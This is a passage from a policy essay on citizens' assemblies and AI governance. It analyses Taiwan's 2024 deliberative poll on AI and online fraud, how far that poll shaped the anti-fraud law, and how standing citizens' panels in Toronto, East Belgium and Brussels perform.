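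But the next government could also ignore it, and nobody could easily show that it had, which is the main argument against breadth. Officials at the ceremony praised the members' work and said it could inspire policy, but didn't name a decision it would affect. Officials have to accept a panel's request for a specific change or explain their refusal, whereas they can present almost any policy as the answer to a request for AI that serves everyone. Vague advice is therefore useful to an authority that wants a panel's approval more than its opinion, and this connects Petit and Oleart's concern to the argument about mandates.

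Supporters of principle-level mandates can fairly reply that such a mandate asks for aims and limits, while the Belgian organisers asked mostly for aims. The organisers discouraged members from saying what the EU should or should not do, which made it hard to state limits. The members wrote their more useful sentences despite this instruction. A better mandate could have named a decision still open in April 2024, such as how the EU should divide its AI investment, and asked which aim should come first when two conflict. The members' preference for several European firms over one champion answers a question of that kind. A minister who wanted to back a single champion would have had to reject their advice openly, whether in 2024 or in 2026.

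## Taiwan, 2024: from a one-day deliberation to law in four months

Belgium's panel deliberated for eight weeks and began after negotiators had settled the law it most wanted to change. Taiwan seems to have done much better. On 23 March 2024, its Ministry of Digital Affairs had 447 residents discuss AI and false information online for an afternoon. By mid-July, the legislature had passed two laws that Audrey Tang, who was digital minister when the residents met, credits to them. "We translated those ideas into law," Tang later said, adding that scam advertisements impersonating real people fell by more than 94% within twelve months.

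If this account is right, Taiwan's case is a serious counterexample to the criticism that deliberation is too slow. The anti-fraud act passed 111 days after the deliberation. Assuming the time horizon of the best AI systems doubles every 129 days, it grew about 1.8-fold in that period, compared with nearly sixfold during the meetings of an average full assembly.

### One afternoon online

The ministry called the event an assembly, but its format was a Deliberative Poll, which researchers at Stanford University run in many countries. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, discusses the subject in small groups, asks experts questions and then answers the questionnaire again. Participants rate proposals the organisers have written in advance, whereas the members in Snohomish County wrote their own.

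The fullest record is the Ministry of Digital Affairs' official report, *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. The organisers used 111, the government's official SMS number, to text 200,000 random phone numbers, and received 1,760 usable replies. They chose participants from the respondents by gender, age and region. They divided the 447 people who attended into 44 groups of about ten, including 12 groups for people who worked in digital industries.

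The participants roughly matched the wider population on the traits the organisers selected for, and Tang has described them as "statistically the same as the wider polity". But about 88% had a college or graduate degree. About 93% needed a computer or the internet for their work, although the organisers had aimed for the national figure of 54%. Fewer than 1% of people who received the text message replied, and an online discussion of AI probably attracted those already comfortable with the subject.

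The groups met for two sessions, each opening with a video of about four and a half minutes. They discussed the options in a briefing handbook and agreed on questions for a panel of academics. Tang says the whole event took five hours. Preparation took much longer. Seven experts had met on 6 February, more than six weeks earlier, to advise on the handbook.

### What the software did

Stanford's online platform replaced human facilitators. It set the order of speakers, limited their time, encouraged quiet participants to speak and discouraged abusive language. It also displayed the agenda and transcribed the discussion as it happened. Without it, the ministry would have needed 44 trained facilitators at once. Participants rated the platform 8.47 out of 10 on offering everyone a chance to take part, but only 7.04 on whether their group had covered the important aspects of the topic.

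Tang also describes how a language model combined ideas from 45 rooms into a "core package". Participants had to convince the other people at their table before an idea could go forward. A vote on the package left "more than 85% of people happy and nobody very unhappy", and Tang's team showed the result to members of parliament.

The official report describes 44 groups but does not mention a language model combining their ideas or a vote on a package. Its percentages come from the questionnaire, where people rated each proposal separately, and several of them are close to 85%. The organisers may have held the vote without publishing it, or Tang may have simplified the survey results. Outsiders cannot check the 85% figure without the text of the package and the vote count.

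### What the participants wanted

After the discussions, 85.3% of participants agreed that large platforms should bear the primary responsibility for protecting the integrity of information, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. The organisers had presented self-regulation and government supervision as alternatives, but most participants supported both. The questionnaire measured support for each option without making participants choose between them, so it gave the ministry little guidance on this point.

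Support for most proposals fell slightly during the afternoon. The biggest change was in support for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content, which dropped from about 83% to 56%. Five hours was evidently enough for many participants to reconsider a popular idea, though the ministry did not publish their reasons. With more time, participants might have designed a narrower requirement, but in this format they could only lower their scores.

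Participants also learned a little, answering about four knowledge questions correctly at the end, up from three and a half. The ministry reports no comparison group that only read the handbook, so it is unknown how much of this gain came from the discussion.

### What officials had already drafted

Two bills matter for Tang's claim. One amended Taiwan's law on electronic signatures, and the other became the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act.

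| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June–August 2023 | The digital ministry consults on changes to the electronic signatures law |
| 29 February 2024 | The Cabinet approves the electronic signatures bill |
| 22 March | The press reports that the Interior Ministry is drafting an anti-fraud law |
| 23 March | The deliberation takes place |
| 17 April | The digital ministry discusses the results with technology companies |
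| 30 April | The legislature passes the electronic signatures bill |
| 9 May | The Cabinet approves the anti-fraud bill |
| 12 July | The legislature passes the anti-fraud act |
| 31 July | The act takes effect |
| 30 November | Detailed rules for advertising platforms take effect |

The deliberation cannot have produced the electronic signatures bill, because the Ministry of Digital Affairs had consulted on it the previous summer and the Cabinet sent it to the legislature more than three weeks before the participants met. The bill's connection with fraud also predated the deliberation. On the day the Cabinet approved the bill, Focus Taiwan (2024) reported that Tang wanted digital signatures verified before anyone could publish investment advertisements on Meta, Google or Line, a messaging service popular in Taiwan. A digital signature uses a certificate from a licensed authority to prove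 who signed an electronic document.

It is harder to tell whether the deliberation sped up the anti-fraud act. The day before the deliberation, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that the Interior Ministry was drafting a special law against fraud and planned to submit it to the legislature in late April. The Cabinet approved the bill on 9 May, slightly behind that schedule, so the deliberation does not seem to have brought it forward. Lawmakers then passed it in 64 days. They had taken 61 days to pass the electronic signatures bill, so this legislature could move at that pace on a bill drafted before the deliberation.

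Politicians also had strong reasons to act without a deliberation. New telecom and online fraud cases rose from 34,947 in 2019 to 229,711 in 2023, according to *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, a report by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog. Lo Cheng-chung, a law professor, said the bills went through "without much debate" and saw their quick passage as a sign of consensus and of public anger about fraud. After the act and its companion bills passed, the Ministry of Justice's press release *打詐四法三讀，展開打詐新篇章* (2024) said they were needed to toughen punishment and provide a legal basis for electronic surveillance.

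The organisers make more modest claims than Tang does. In its official report, the digital ministry describes the public's opinions as in line with the anti-fraud draft, but does not say they were its source. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the participants and the questions but mentions no law.

The participants may still have influenced the act. Nearly seven weeks passed between the deliberation and the Cabinet's approval, enough time to change the clauses on platforms, and the digital ministry would have had a say in those. Evidence that voters of all parties wanted tougher rules may also have reassured legislators. Comparing the Interior Ministry's draft from before 23 March with the text of 9 May would help to settle the matter. Without that comparison, we can conclude only that the deliberation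 joined a legislative effort already under way and may have strengthened it.

### The questions and the law compared

Another test is whether the act contains what the participants discussed. The percentages in the table are the shares who agreed after the deliberation.

| Question to participants | Proposals they supported | Nearest provision in the anti-fraud law |
|---|---|---|
| Should platforms regulate themselves more, or should government supervise them more? | Both; substantial fines for platforms that misuse AI (86%) | Government supervision of large advertising platforms, with fines |
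| How should platforms use AI to analyse new threats? | Detect AI-generated posts and label them (88%) | Disclosure of AI-generated images of people, but only in advertisements |
| How should platforms use AI to help users maintain the integrity of information? | AI answers that draw on diverse sources (90%); suspension of users who seriously break the standards (87%) | Removal of fraudulent advertisements within 24 hours of an official notice |
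| How should platforms use AI to raise standards? | Lessons in recognising AI-generated content (83%); citizens' oversight of fact-checking (79%) | Fraud-prevention plans and regular transparency reports |

The act only partly overlaps with what participants discussed. They discussed false information in general, whereas the act deals with fraud. Much of the act concerns prison sentences, which nobody had asked them about. Chin's *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams* describes prison terms of three to ten years for severe fraud and a companion bill on police surveillance devices.

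The closest match between the deliberation and the bills may be on foreign companies. Participants had asked how Taiwan could enforce penalties against them. The bills the Cabinet approved in May required foreign platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan and let the government slow or block the services of serious offenders. But enforcement was an obvious problem for anyone drafting such a law, so the match does not prove that the idea came from the participants.

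The act combats scam advertisements mainly by requiring platforms to verify who is paying for them. None of the proposals in the published survey results includes this requirement. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly* comes closest, listing "reliable verification mechanisms" among the day's outcomes. Tang had already proposed verifying advertisers in February.

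The duty to check advertisers' identities, which officials proposed, is also likely to stay useful longer than some of the proposals participants rated most highly, such as requiring platforms to detect AI-generated posts. Detectors have to improve whenever the fakes do, but a platform can check an advertiser's identity however convincing the video is.

Tang put the participants' opinions to use sooner outside the legislature, presenting them to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on 17 April, 25 days after the event. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang asked the companies to respond to the public's wishes on labels, sources and the suspension of deceptive accounts. Google's representative described a labelling tool that YouTube had launched in March, and Meta's said that deliberations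 in four other countries had produced similar requests. The companies mostly reported work they had already begun, but they had to answer specific public demands within a month of the event, which the Belgian panel never achieved.

### From the act to working rules

The act passed four months after the deliberation, but platforms had longer to comply with all of it. In September 2024, the Ministry of Digital Affairs named the companies it would supervise: Google, Meta, Line and TikTok, which together run six large platforms. The detailed rules on verifying advertisers, disclosing information and removing scam advertisements took effect on 30 November, just over eight months after the deliberation (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2024). The companies submitted their fraud-prevention plans in May 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025), and the ministry later penalised Meta for breaking the act.

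In December 2025, about 17 months after passing the act, the legislature amended it to lower the threshold for high-value fraud from NT$5 million to NT$1 million (about US$32,000) and raise the penalties for larger sums. The amendments also let prosecutors have suspicious accounts flagged and frozen. The interior minister, Liu Shyh-fang, said the aim was to increase penalties and speed up proceedings (Taipei Times, 2025). Other amendments encouraged offenders to compensate victims quickly, and raised sentences for people who work with fraud gangs, because more gangs were recruiting minors and elderly people.

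Little of this had to do with progress in AI. The amendments mainly concerned criminals, courts and banks, although the Taipei Times reports that legislators also passed a resolution urging closer supervision of advertising platforms. Fraudsters did change how they used AI, and officials responded without a new law. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs described gangs that mass-produced fraudulent content with AI and switched accounts frequently. The ministry asked platforms to keep updating their detection systems, block banned advertisers from returning and warn users about suspicious private messages. Taiwan could keep its measures up to date because a ministry had continuing authority over the platforms.

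### What the 94% measures

Tang's 94% figure probably comes from a weekly scan of online advertisements that the Ministry of Digital Affairs began in December 2023. The ministry's *United Against Fraud* (2026) reports that detected impersonation advertisements fell 98%, from a peak of 38,139 a week in 2024 to an average of about 670 a week in June 2026. A 94% fall from the same peak would leave about 2,300 a week, a plausible level for 2025. The 2026 release does not include the 94% figure, so the connection is unconfirmed.

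The scan counts only advertisements that the ministry's system recognises as impersonation, so it misses some and does not measure victims or money. Comparing the worst week with a later average also makes the fall look bigger than comparing two averages would. The ministry says only that the peak came in 2024, so some of the fall may have come before the act took effect. Even so, few of these problems could make a small decline look like one of 98%, and advertisements for fake investments fell by 99% in the same scans.

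Advertisements were a sensible target. The National Police Agency's *劉世芳：內政部公布打詐儀錶板 提升全民防詐意識* (2024), a notice about the government's new fraud statistics, reports that in 97.9% of online investment scam cases in July 2024, victims first met the fraudsters through an advertisement on Meta's platforms.

Figures on fraud as a whole are much less encouraging. TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025) reports that investment scams fell from 186 a day in December 2024 to 90 in March 2025, and other scams from 314 to 250, a combined drop from 500 a day to 340. But Focus Taiwan's *CIB warns public to stay alert to fake AI police, prosecutor fraud* (2025) reports that police counted 530 cases a day in July 2025, with daily losses of NT$275 million (US$9.1 million). In the first seven months of that year, criminals posing as police officers or prosecutors took NT$6.2 billion,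 an average of nearly NT$2 million per victim.

Tang has also applied the 94% figure to "deepfake impersonation scams", a wider category than advertisements, and called the problem close to solved. That is hard to accept given the losses to fake police officers, who also impersonate people and increasingly use AI to do it. Some fraudsters may have changed their methods. Mashdigi's *Meta removed 7.8 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan* reports Meta's warning that gangs were moving from advertisements to private messages.

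Total losses before and after the act are hard to compare reliably. The Control Yuan gives losses of NT$7.33 billion for all of 2022, while the police figure for July 2025 implies about NT$8.5 billion in one month. A difference that large suggests the two agencies count different things. The evidence supports the claim that scam advertisements became much rarer, but not that Taiwanese people lost less money to fraud.

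### Where Taiwan saved time

Work done before 2024 saved time in several ways. The government already had a trusted SMS number, so it could recruit participants faster than by post. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which organised the event with Stanford, had run national online deliberations in 2021 and 2022. The remedy was also familiar, because Meta already checked the identity of people who bought political advertisements.

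The format also saved time because participants didn't have to choose topics, draft proposals or negotiate the wording, which took the Belgian panel most of its second and third weekends. Prewritten options let the ministry have the results analysed and presented to companies within four weeks.

But the short deliberation saved less time than it might seem. If the ministry had followed Snohomish County's schedule of three weekends over five weeks, starting on 23 March, the participants would have finished in late April, before the Cabinet approved the anti-fraud bill and eleven weeks before the legislature passed it. Even a convention like France's, with almost four months of meetings, would have ended around the time of the final vote. Taiwan was fast mainly because officials drafted the law at the same time and had the authority to act on it. A government that holds its assembly while it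 prepares a bill could save most of the same time and still give members several weekends to deliberate.

### What a shorter deliberation loses

There is little research on whether those extra weekends are worth having. The OECD's guidelines recommend at least four full days of in-person meetings. The OECD bases its warning about rushed decisions on the experience of many organisers, not on an experiment that gave similar groups different amounts of time.

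*Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare* (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015) describes the nearest thing to such an experiment, an American trial in which people were randomly assigned to one of four kinds of deliberation or to a group that only read the briefing material. The deliberations lasted from about two hours to two and a half days. All four changed at least one measure of knowledge or attitudes compared with reading alone, so even a two-hour discussion can have an effect. But some groups met online and others in person, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of time. The measures also don't show whether the longer groups would have given officials better advice.

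In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer examined when members of a four-day citizens' jury on a road through the Queensland rainforest changed their views. Those views changed more while members were receiving information and thinking about it than during the formal discussion that followed. This favours short formats with good briefings, although the evidence comes from one small jury. The finding also concerns changes in opinion, and a group may still need the later days to work out a proposal its members can agree on.

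The Citizens' Initiative Review in Oregon gives some evidence on that task. About two dozen voters study a ballot measure and write a page of findings for other voters. The early reviews, from 2010, lasted five days. In 2014 the organisers cut them to about four and tried the shorter version in Colorado and Arizona too. The researchers who evaluated the reviews, including John Gastil and Katherine Knobloch, still judged the deliberation good overall. So organisers can probably save a day without ruining the result. But the ballot measures and places also changed, and a cut from five days to four is little evidence of what would happen with a cut to one afternoon.

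The studies suggest that people can learn and reconsider their opinions in a few hours. They provide much less evidence that people can write a workable rule in that time, or find a flaw in the options they were given. In Taiwan, for example, participants became doubtful about disclosing algorithms but had no way to propose an alternative. A better test would give the same question and briefing to several random groups, some for an afternoon and some for several weekends, and have officials assess the recommendations without knowing which group wrote them.

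### What would not carry over to frontier AI

Taiwan's participants deliberated about scam advertisements, which many of them had seen on their own phones and hardly anyone would defend in public. Frontier AI is much more divisive, because experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are and strict limits could delay benefits that many people want. The question in Taiwan most like this kind of dispute was whether companies or the government should be responsible, and participants endorsed both answers.

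Taiwan also had leverage over the platforms concerned, because they sell advertisements to Taiwanese customers and the government could fine them or slow their service. Governments can likewise restrict the use of a frontier model within their borders, but most have no direct power over a company that trains one abroad.

Feedback on rules for frontier AI would also be harder to get. Taiwan's digital ministry could scan advertisements every week, see whether its rules worked and ask platforms for changes. Nobody can count near-catastrophes from frontier AI in the same way, so a rule could fail for years before anyone noticed.

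Taiwan's record shows how much the choice of subject matters. Its general law on AI, the Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act, covers research, industry, safety and rights. The legislature passed it on 23 December 2025, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* (2025). That was 21 months after the deliberation, although Taiwan still had the same SMS number, online platform and digital ministry.

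Some questions about frontier AI are narrow enough for people to discuss in an afternoon. A ministry that had drafted two rules on when an AI system must identify itself to callers could ask 450 people to discuss both and choose one. The ministry would learn less from this format if it asked whether a company should be free to train a much more capable model, because the best answer might involve conditions missing from the options.

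## Standing citizens' panels in Toronto, East Belgium and Brussels

Taiwan could consult the public in an afternoon partly because much of the groundwork was already in place. A standing panel also keeps the citizens' body itself in place between questions. Supporters expect quicker advice, because nobody has to set up a new assembly for each question. They also expect the panel to be able to revise its advice when the facts change, which the Belgian panel on AI could not do once it had dissolved.

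Toronto, East Belgium and the Brussels region have each set up a standing citizens' panel. Only the Brussels panel has taken up AI, and only as part of a wider subject, but the three designs differ enough that comparing them shows where a permanent panel saves time.

### Toronto: one panel for many questions

Toronto's planning department created its Planning Review Panel in 2015 to hear what residents thought of its plans for housing, streets and parks. On 4 September the department wrote to 12,000 random households, and more than 500 people volunteered. A lottery on 7 October picked 28 of them to match the city's population by age, gender, district and other traits.

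Members served for two years without pay, though the city covered their travel and offered childcare. They spent four Saturdays that autumn learning about planning from 17 speakers, and agreed on six principles to guide their later work, including affordability and safety. Regular meetings began on 23 January 2016, 20 weeks after the letters went out. The last meeting was in November 2017, when all members' terms ended.

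The planning department chose the topics, with some input from members, and looked for projects that advice could still influence. This account comes from Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, whose entry on the panel lacks citations. A typical meeting covered two topics. Planners and outside guests spoke, members talked at small tables and then as a full group, and support staff wrote a summary for the members to approve. The city promised to cite the panel's advice in reports to the council, but it did not promise to adopt the advice or explain a refusal.

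The *Civic Lottery Invitiation Package* from MASS LBP, the firm that ran the panel, lists the dates of all 12 regular meetings. Based on those dates, a question that came up on a random day between the first meeting and the last would have waited five weeks on average for the next meeting. One that came up just after the meeting of 14 May 2016 would have waited 17 weeks, because the panel did not meet in the summer.

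Members had little time for each question. The City of Toronto's *Summary of Results from the Toronto Planning Review Panel Meeting* (2017) shows that they answered four questions about recreation centres and six about high-rise homes for families in that single day in May. The invitation allowed five hours for a regular meeting, so each topic got about half the time that Taiwan's participants spent on theirs. The planners had asked only about the recreation buildings, but many members thought it made little sense to discuss these without the activities inside them.

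### From advice to action in Toronto

In July 2019 Toronto's city council asked its planners to consider allowing more duplexes, townhouses and small apartment blocks in areas of mostly detached houses. On 7 December the chief planner put the question to the 32 members then serving on the Planning Review Panel, who answered the same day. The City of Toronto's *Summary of Advice from the Planning Review Panel* (2019) reports that most members wanted these denser types to make up roughly half the homes in such areas, while a few wanted the mix left largely as it was. Some worried that owners would rent the new homes to tourists, though the summary notes that a tribunal ruling from the previous month might reduce that risk. A one-off assembly that had heard from its experts in the summer would have missed the ruling.

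The council received the panel's advice less than five months after asking the question. But it took until May 2023, 41 months after the panel met, to legalise buildings of up to four homes across the city.

The other case is the study of high-rise homes that members discussed in May 2016. The council adopted draft guidelines almost 14 months later, in July 2017, and told staff to apply them at once to new buildings with more than 20 homes. The City of Toronto's *Final Recommendation Report* (2020) found that the share of projects with the recommended mix, at least 15% two-bedroom and 10% three-bedroom homes, rose from 31% to 63%. NRU Toronto's *Growing Up Downtown* (2020) reported that a council committee approved an updated version in July 2020, which still needed the full council's vote.

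The panel had made a mix of home sizes in every building one of its priorities. But the planners had also consulted families, architects and developers, so it is hard to tell how much the panel contributed. The city improved its guidelines over three years of use, as defenders of standing panels hope will happen, but planning staff made the improvements. The panel members who had given the advice left office in 2017.

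### East Belgium: a council that sets the agenda

Belgium's German-speaking Community, often called East Belgium, has about 80,000 people and a 25-member parliament. In February 2019 the parliament passed a law that divides the work of a standing panel between two bodies. Chwalisz's *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* describes how this arrangement works.

In East Belgium, a citizens' council of 24 people sits permanently. Members serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months. The council draws their replacements by lot from people who have already served on one of its panels. It chooses a topic and convenes a separate panel of 25 to 50 residents, also drawn by lot. The panel meets at least three times over three months and writes recommendations. The parliament must debate these at least twice, and the council then monitors what politicians do about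 them. The parliament employs full-time staff to organise the process.

The council first met in September 2019 and chose care for sick and elderly people as its first topic. The panel started work in March 2020, paused because of the pandemic and reported that autumn. Even without a pandemic, this design is not especially quick. If a lottery takes three to eight weeks, as the OECD found, and the panel then meets for three months, its advice arrives 16 to 21 weeks after the council chooses a topic.

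East Belgium benefits from letting its council choose the subject. Officials picked the subject of the European panel on virtual worlds, whereas an East Belgian council in the same position could have chosen AI.

The council also outlasts each panel, so it is responsible for noticing when politicians ignore a recommendation. But the panel that wrote the recommendation has disbanded by then. If a fact changes, the council can ask for a new panel, which has to go through the same stages.

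### Brussels: a new group each cycle

The Brussels region started a permanent citizens' assembly on climate in 2023. For each cycle, the region draws a new group of 65 to 100 residents by lot to study one theme and advise the regional government. Under the original plan, some former members choose the next theme and others follow up on past recommendations. Ministers must give a first response within three months and a fuller account after a year.

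The fourth cycle concerns responsible and sustainable digital technology. About 65 residents first met on 10 October 2026, and Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, expects them to deliver their recommendations in February 2027, about four months later. If the three-month rule still applies, the government's first response should follow by May.

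The members' main task is to reconcile digital technology with the region's climate goals. They will also consider access to online services (40% of residents aged 16 to 74 struggle with digital tools), dependence on technology companies, and the use of data and AI. FARI, an AI institute run by two Brussels universities, is one of the outside experts. It suggests speakers and visits, comments on early proposals and checks facts. This could help the members avoid relying on outdated premises, because somebody who follows AI closely will read the draft recommendations shortly before they are finished.

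| | Toronto | East Belgium | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | 28 residents, later 32 | A council of 24, plus panels of 25–50 | 65–100 residents |
| Term | Two years | 18 months on the council, about three months on a panel | One cycle |
| Who chooses topics | City planners, with some input from members | The council | Former members, under the original plan |
| Replacement of members | All at once | A third of the council every six months; a new panel for each topic | All at once, each cycle |
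| Official response | Planners cite the advice in reports | At least two parliamentary debates | A first response in three months and an account after a year, under the original plan |
| Time to advice | Five weeks' wait on average, then one meeting | 16–21 weeks from choice of topic | About four months from first session |

### Which stages permanence shortens

All three places avoid having to organise each panel from scratch. They already have a budget, staff and a routine, and officials know what to do with the advice. Chwalisz lists the money and effort this saves among the main reasons for making assemblies permanent.

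Only Toronto's panel could also start on a new question without another lottery or another four Saturdays of introductory learning. Although the institutions in East Belgium and Brussels are permanent, most of the people who deliberate are new to the work each time.

Discussion takes as long in a standing panel as in any other panel. Toronto's meetings were short because the planners asked for quick reactions to work in progress, which a one-off group could also have given in an afternoon.

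Making a panel permanent does not speed up the official response either, as the 41 months in Toronto show. Deadlines are more likely to help. The Brussels parliament also runs committees, separate from the climate assembly, in which 45 residents sit with 15 of its members. Those members have six months to follow up on the recommendations, and the committee then meets again to hear the results.

What panel members learn would go out of date faster with AI than with city planning. What Toronto's members learned about zoning in 2015 was still true in 2017, but the time horizon of the best AI systems grows about 50-fold over a two-year term if it doubles every 129 days. A standing panel on AI could keep its principles and its habit of questioning experts, but it would need a new briefing on what AI systems can do before almost every decision. It would therefore save less time on learning than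 Toronto's panel did, and members who relied on their original training might be worse informed than a newly recruited group.

### A new capability and two ways to respond

Suppose a county, on its citizens' advice, has banned automated emergency operators because they misunderstand frightened callers. If a new model understands these callers as well as trained staff do, the county has to decide whether to lift the ban.

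Deciding to hold a one-off assembly would take four weeks, on an optimistic estimate. Preparation and recruitment take another 12 weeks, and the meetings take five, the average for a jury or panel. The comparison assumes a standing panel with Toronto's calendar, whose staff write a new briefing while the question waits for the next meeting. For fairness, its members also get five weeks of meetings. Officials take eight weeks to respond in every case.

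| Stage | One-off assembly | Standing panel, average wait | Standing panel, longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to hold it | 4 weeks | none | none |
| Preparation and recruitment, or wait for a meeting | 12 weeks | 5 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Meetings | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Official response | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Total | 29 weeks | 18 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Growth in time horizon before the advice (*D* = 129 days) | 2.2× | 1.5× | 2.3× |

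The standing panel saves 11 weeks on average, but it saves no time if the model appears at the start of a long summer break. A standing panel on AI would therefore need a rule for calling extra meetings. The rule is easy to write, but the meetings would take up more time for members with jobs and families.

The standing panel has a bigger advantage when a decision needs to be revisited. Suppose the panel lifts the ban, and six months later another county reports that the new operator often fails callers with strong accents. The same members, or most of them, can review their reasons and give new advice ten weeks later. A one-off assembly would no longer exist. Its replacement would need 21 weeks, and the new members would have to work out from a written report why their predecessors accepted the system.

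Neither body would have to meet if members had banned the systems because callers in danger deserve a person on the line.

### Calls for a standing panel on AI in Britain

In November 2023, while governments and companies met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, a People's Panel on AI followed the public events around it. The campaign group Connected by Data organised the panel, whose 11 members were chosen by lottery and spent about a week listening to speakers and discussing what they heard. Their fifth recommendation was to continue the national conversation on AI and keep the panel. Most members agreed to stay involved, according to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023), and the organisers planned a series of video meetings. Connected by Data also commissioned an independent evaluation, which was nearly finished two weeks after the event, but an evaluation of 11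 people over one week could not show how a larger group would work over several years.

The panel had members who wanted to continue, but no public authority had promised to listen to it or pay for it. A standing panel that depends on project grants can last only as long as the grants do. Connected by Data's *People's Panel bulletin* (2024) describes members speaking at conferences and joining a workshop on technology in schools, and includes a request for readers to sponsor the panel's work. Connected by Data later ran a six-member advisory panel for a research project, Public Voices in AI, from April 2024 to March 2025. The organisation expects to close in March 2027, according to its *Data and AI public engagement* (2026).

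The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) renews the call for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. It proposes that the British government create one, with lasting funding and the university as its partner. The proposal came out of a one-day event in March with 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. People at several of the 13 discussion tables independently suggested such an assembly, and the university calls this the day's most significant finding.

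That is decent evidence that people who work with AI policy see a gap. It is weaker evidence about the wider public, because many of the participants came as representatives of organisations. The university also wrote the final recommendations itself and would gain a role from this one. A 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is better evidence of public demand. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that 60% of British adults surveyed felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions on AI. But people who want more say may not want a standing assembly.

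Oliver Escobar, the professor of public policy who designed the event, describes the day as "deliberately slowed down, analogue, face-to-face, human-paced" and argues that people lose the chance to think about what matters when everything moves at the speed of AI. This argument resembles Sheldon Wolin's view that democratic judgement needs time. But a conversation can be unhurried and still finish in a day, as this one did. The work around the conversation is mostly what takes months, and a standing panel could reduce some of that work without hurrying anyone.

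The Edinburgh proposal does not specify how many members the assembly would have, how long they would serve, who would choose the topics or how the government would have to respond to the advice. The three existing bodies show that whether a permanent assembly saves time depends on these choices. An assembly on the Brussels model would recruit a new group for each theme. One on the Toronto model could take up a new question in weeks, but officials would control the agenda.

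Britain's government has a standing panel on AI, but its members are experts rather than citizens chosen by lottery. The Government Digital Service held the first meeting of this Responsible AI Advisory Panel in March 2026. Jeni Tennison, the head of Connected by Data, chairs it, and ministers attend. Officials evidently see value in a body they can consult repeatedly on AI.

### Whether members become insiders

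People who spend two years with planners may start to think like planners. They learn the department's vocabulary, hear about its budget problems and get to know the staff. At some point they stop resembling the public they were chosen by lottery to represent.

It is unclear from the Toronto record whether panel members had absorbed the department's outlook. At the May 2016 meeting, after seven months in office, they agreed with all four of the needs that staff had identified for recreation centres, and with every issue on the lists for high-rise homes. That may simply mean the lists were good. Members also criticised the scope of the question, added concerns such as soundproofing, and argued that money from developers should go to the neighbourhoods that most needed it. Comparing their answers with those of a fresh random group would have settled the question, but nobody seems to have done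 so.

Replacing members regularly is the usual remedy, but the panel loses experience. Toronto replaced everyone after two years, so it had to repeat its 20-week start-up process. East Belgium's council replaces only a third of its members at a time, so those who stay can explain past decisions to the newcomers. But the newcomers have all served on a panel before, so nobody joins the council as a complete outsider.

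Organisers sometimes want experienced members. Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* explains that the six people on its advisory panel were recruited for their varied past experience of public engagement. Such experience is useful for advising researchers on how to involve the public. A panel that speaks for the public on how much risk to accept has a stronger reason to include people who have never taken part in public engagement.

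### Whether lobbyists learn whom to approach

Chwalisz argues that choosing members by lottery protects a citizens' body from capture, because interest groups cannot choose who sits on it. The protection is strongest when members meet only briefly. If the same 28 people advise on AI for two years, a company has time to find out who they are, invite them to events and supply them with research that favors its position.

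Toronto offers only a weak test, because its panel had little that a lobbyist would want. Members could not approve or reject individual buildings, which is where a developer's money is at stake. The lottery did not keep the industry out. One member was an architect and developer of high-rise apartments, who gave the panel prepared remarks on high-rise homes for families. This was less worrying than a private approach would be, because the member spoke openly, alongside a father and son who campaign for families in such buildings, and the others could allow for the speaker's interests.

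East Belgium's division of labour is a better defence against lobbying. A company might win over council members and get its preferred topic onto the agenda, but it could not know who would sit on the panel that writes the recommendations. However, each panel has to be recruited and taught from scratch, so the process loses much of the speed of a standing body. Far more money is at stake in frontier AI than in East Belgium, and a public register of contacts between panel members and companies would be a sensible minimum.

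### Whether people drop out

Volunteers for Toronto's panel had to attend all four training days and at least 10 of the 12 regular meetings, always on Saturdays. About 4% of the invited households produced a volunteer, compared with nearly 7% of those who received letters for the Belgian panel on AI, which took only three weekends. The two cases differed in many other ways, but a longer commitment probably narrows the range of people who apply, and a lottery among the volunteers cannot fully correct for that.

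Short panels lose few members; the two European panels each lost less than a tenth over three weekends. A two-year panel would presumably lose more. Pay, childcare and a reserve list help, and East Belgium's shorter terms limit the problem. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė also found evidence that fewer people drop out when public officials have committed to the process. If so, members of a standing panel are most likely to leave when they suspect nobody is using their advice.

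### Whether there is a decision to inform

A permanent body meets on a fixed schedule, so some meetings will fall when no authority is about to decide anything. Officials may then invent a topic, or members may write general statements like the weaker ones from the Belgian panel.

Toronto mostly avoided this because its planners always had projects under way and chose the ones at a suitable stage. That choice also let them avoid subjects on which they didn't want advice. In Brussels, the region's parties failed for well over a year after the June 2024 election to form a government, and ministers could do little beyond routine business. An assembly can keep to its schedule through such a period, but nobody has the authority to adopt its larger proposals. Missions Publiques' *Brussels inaugurates its first permanent climate assembly* describes a plan to evaluate the first cycles, rightly, in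 part by how well officials followed up.

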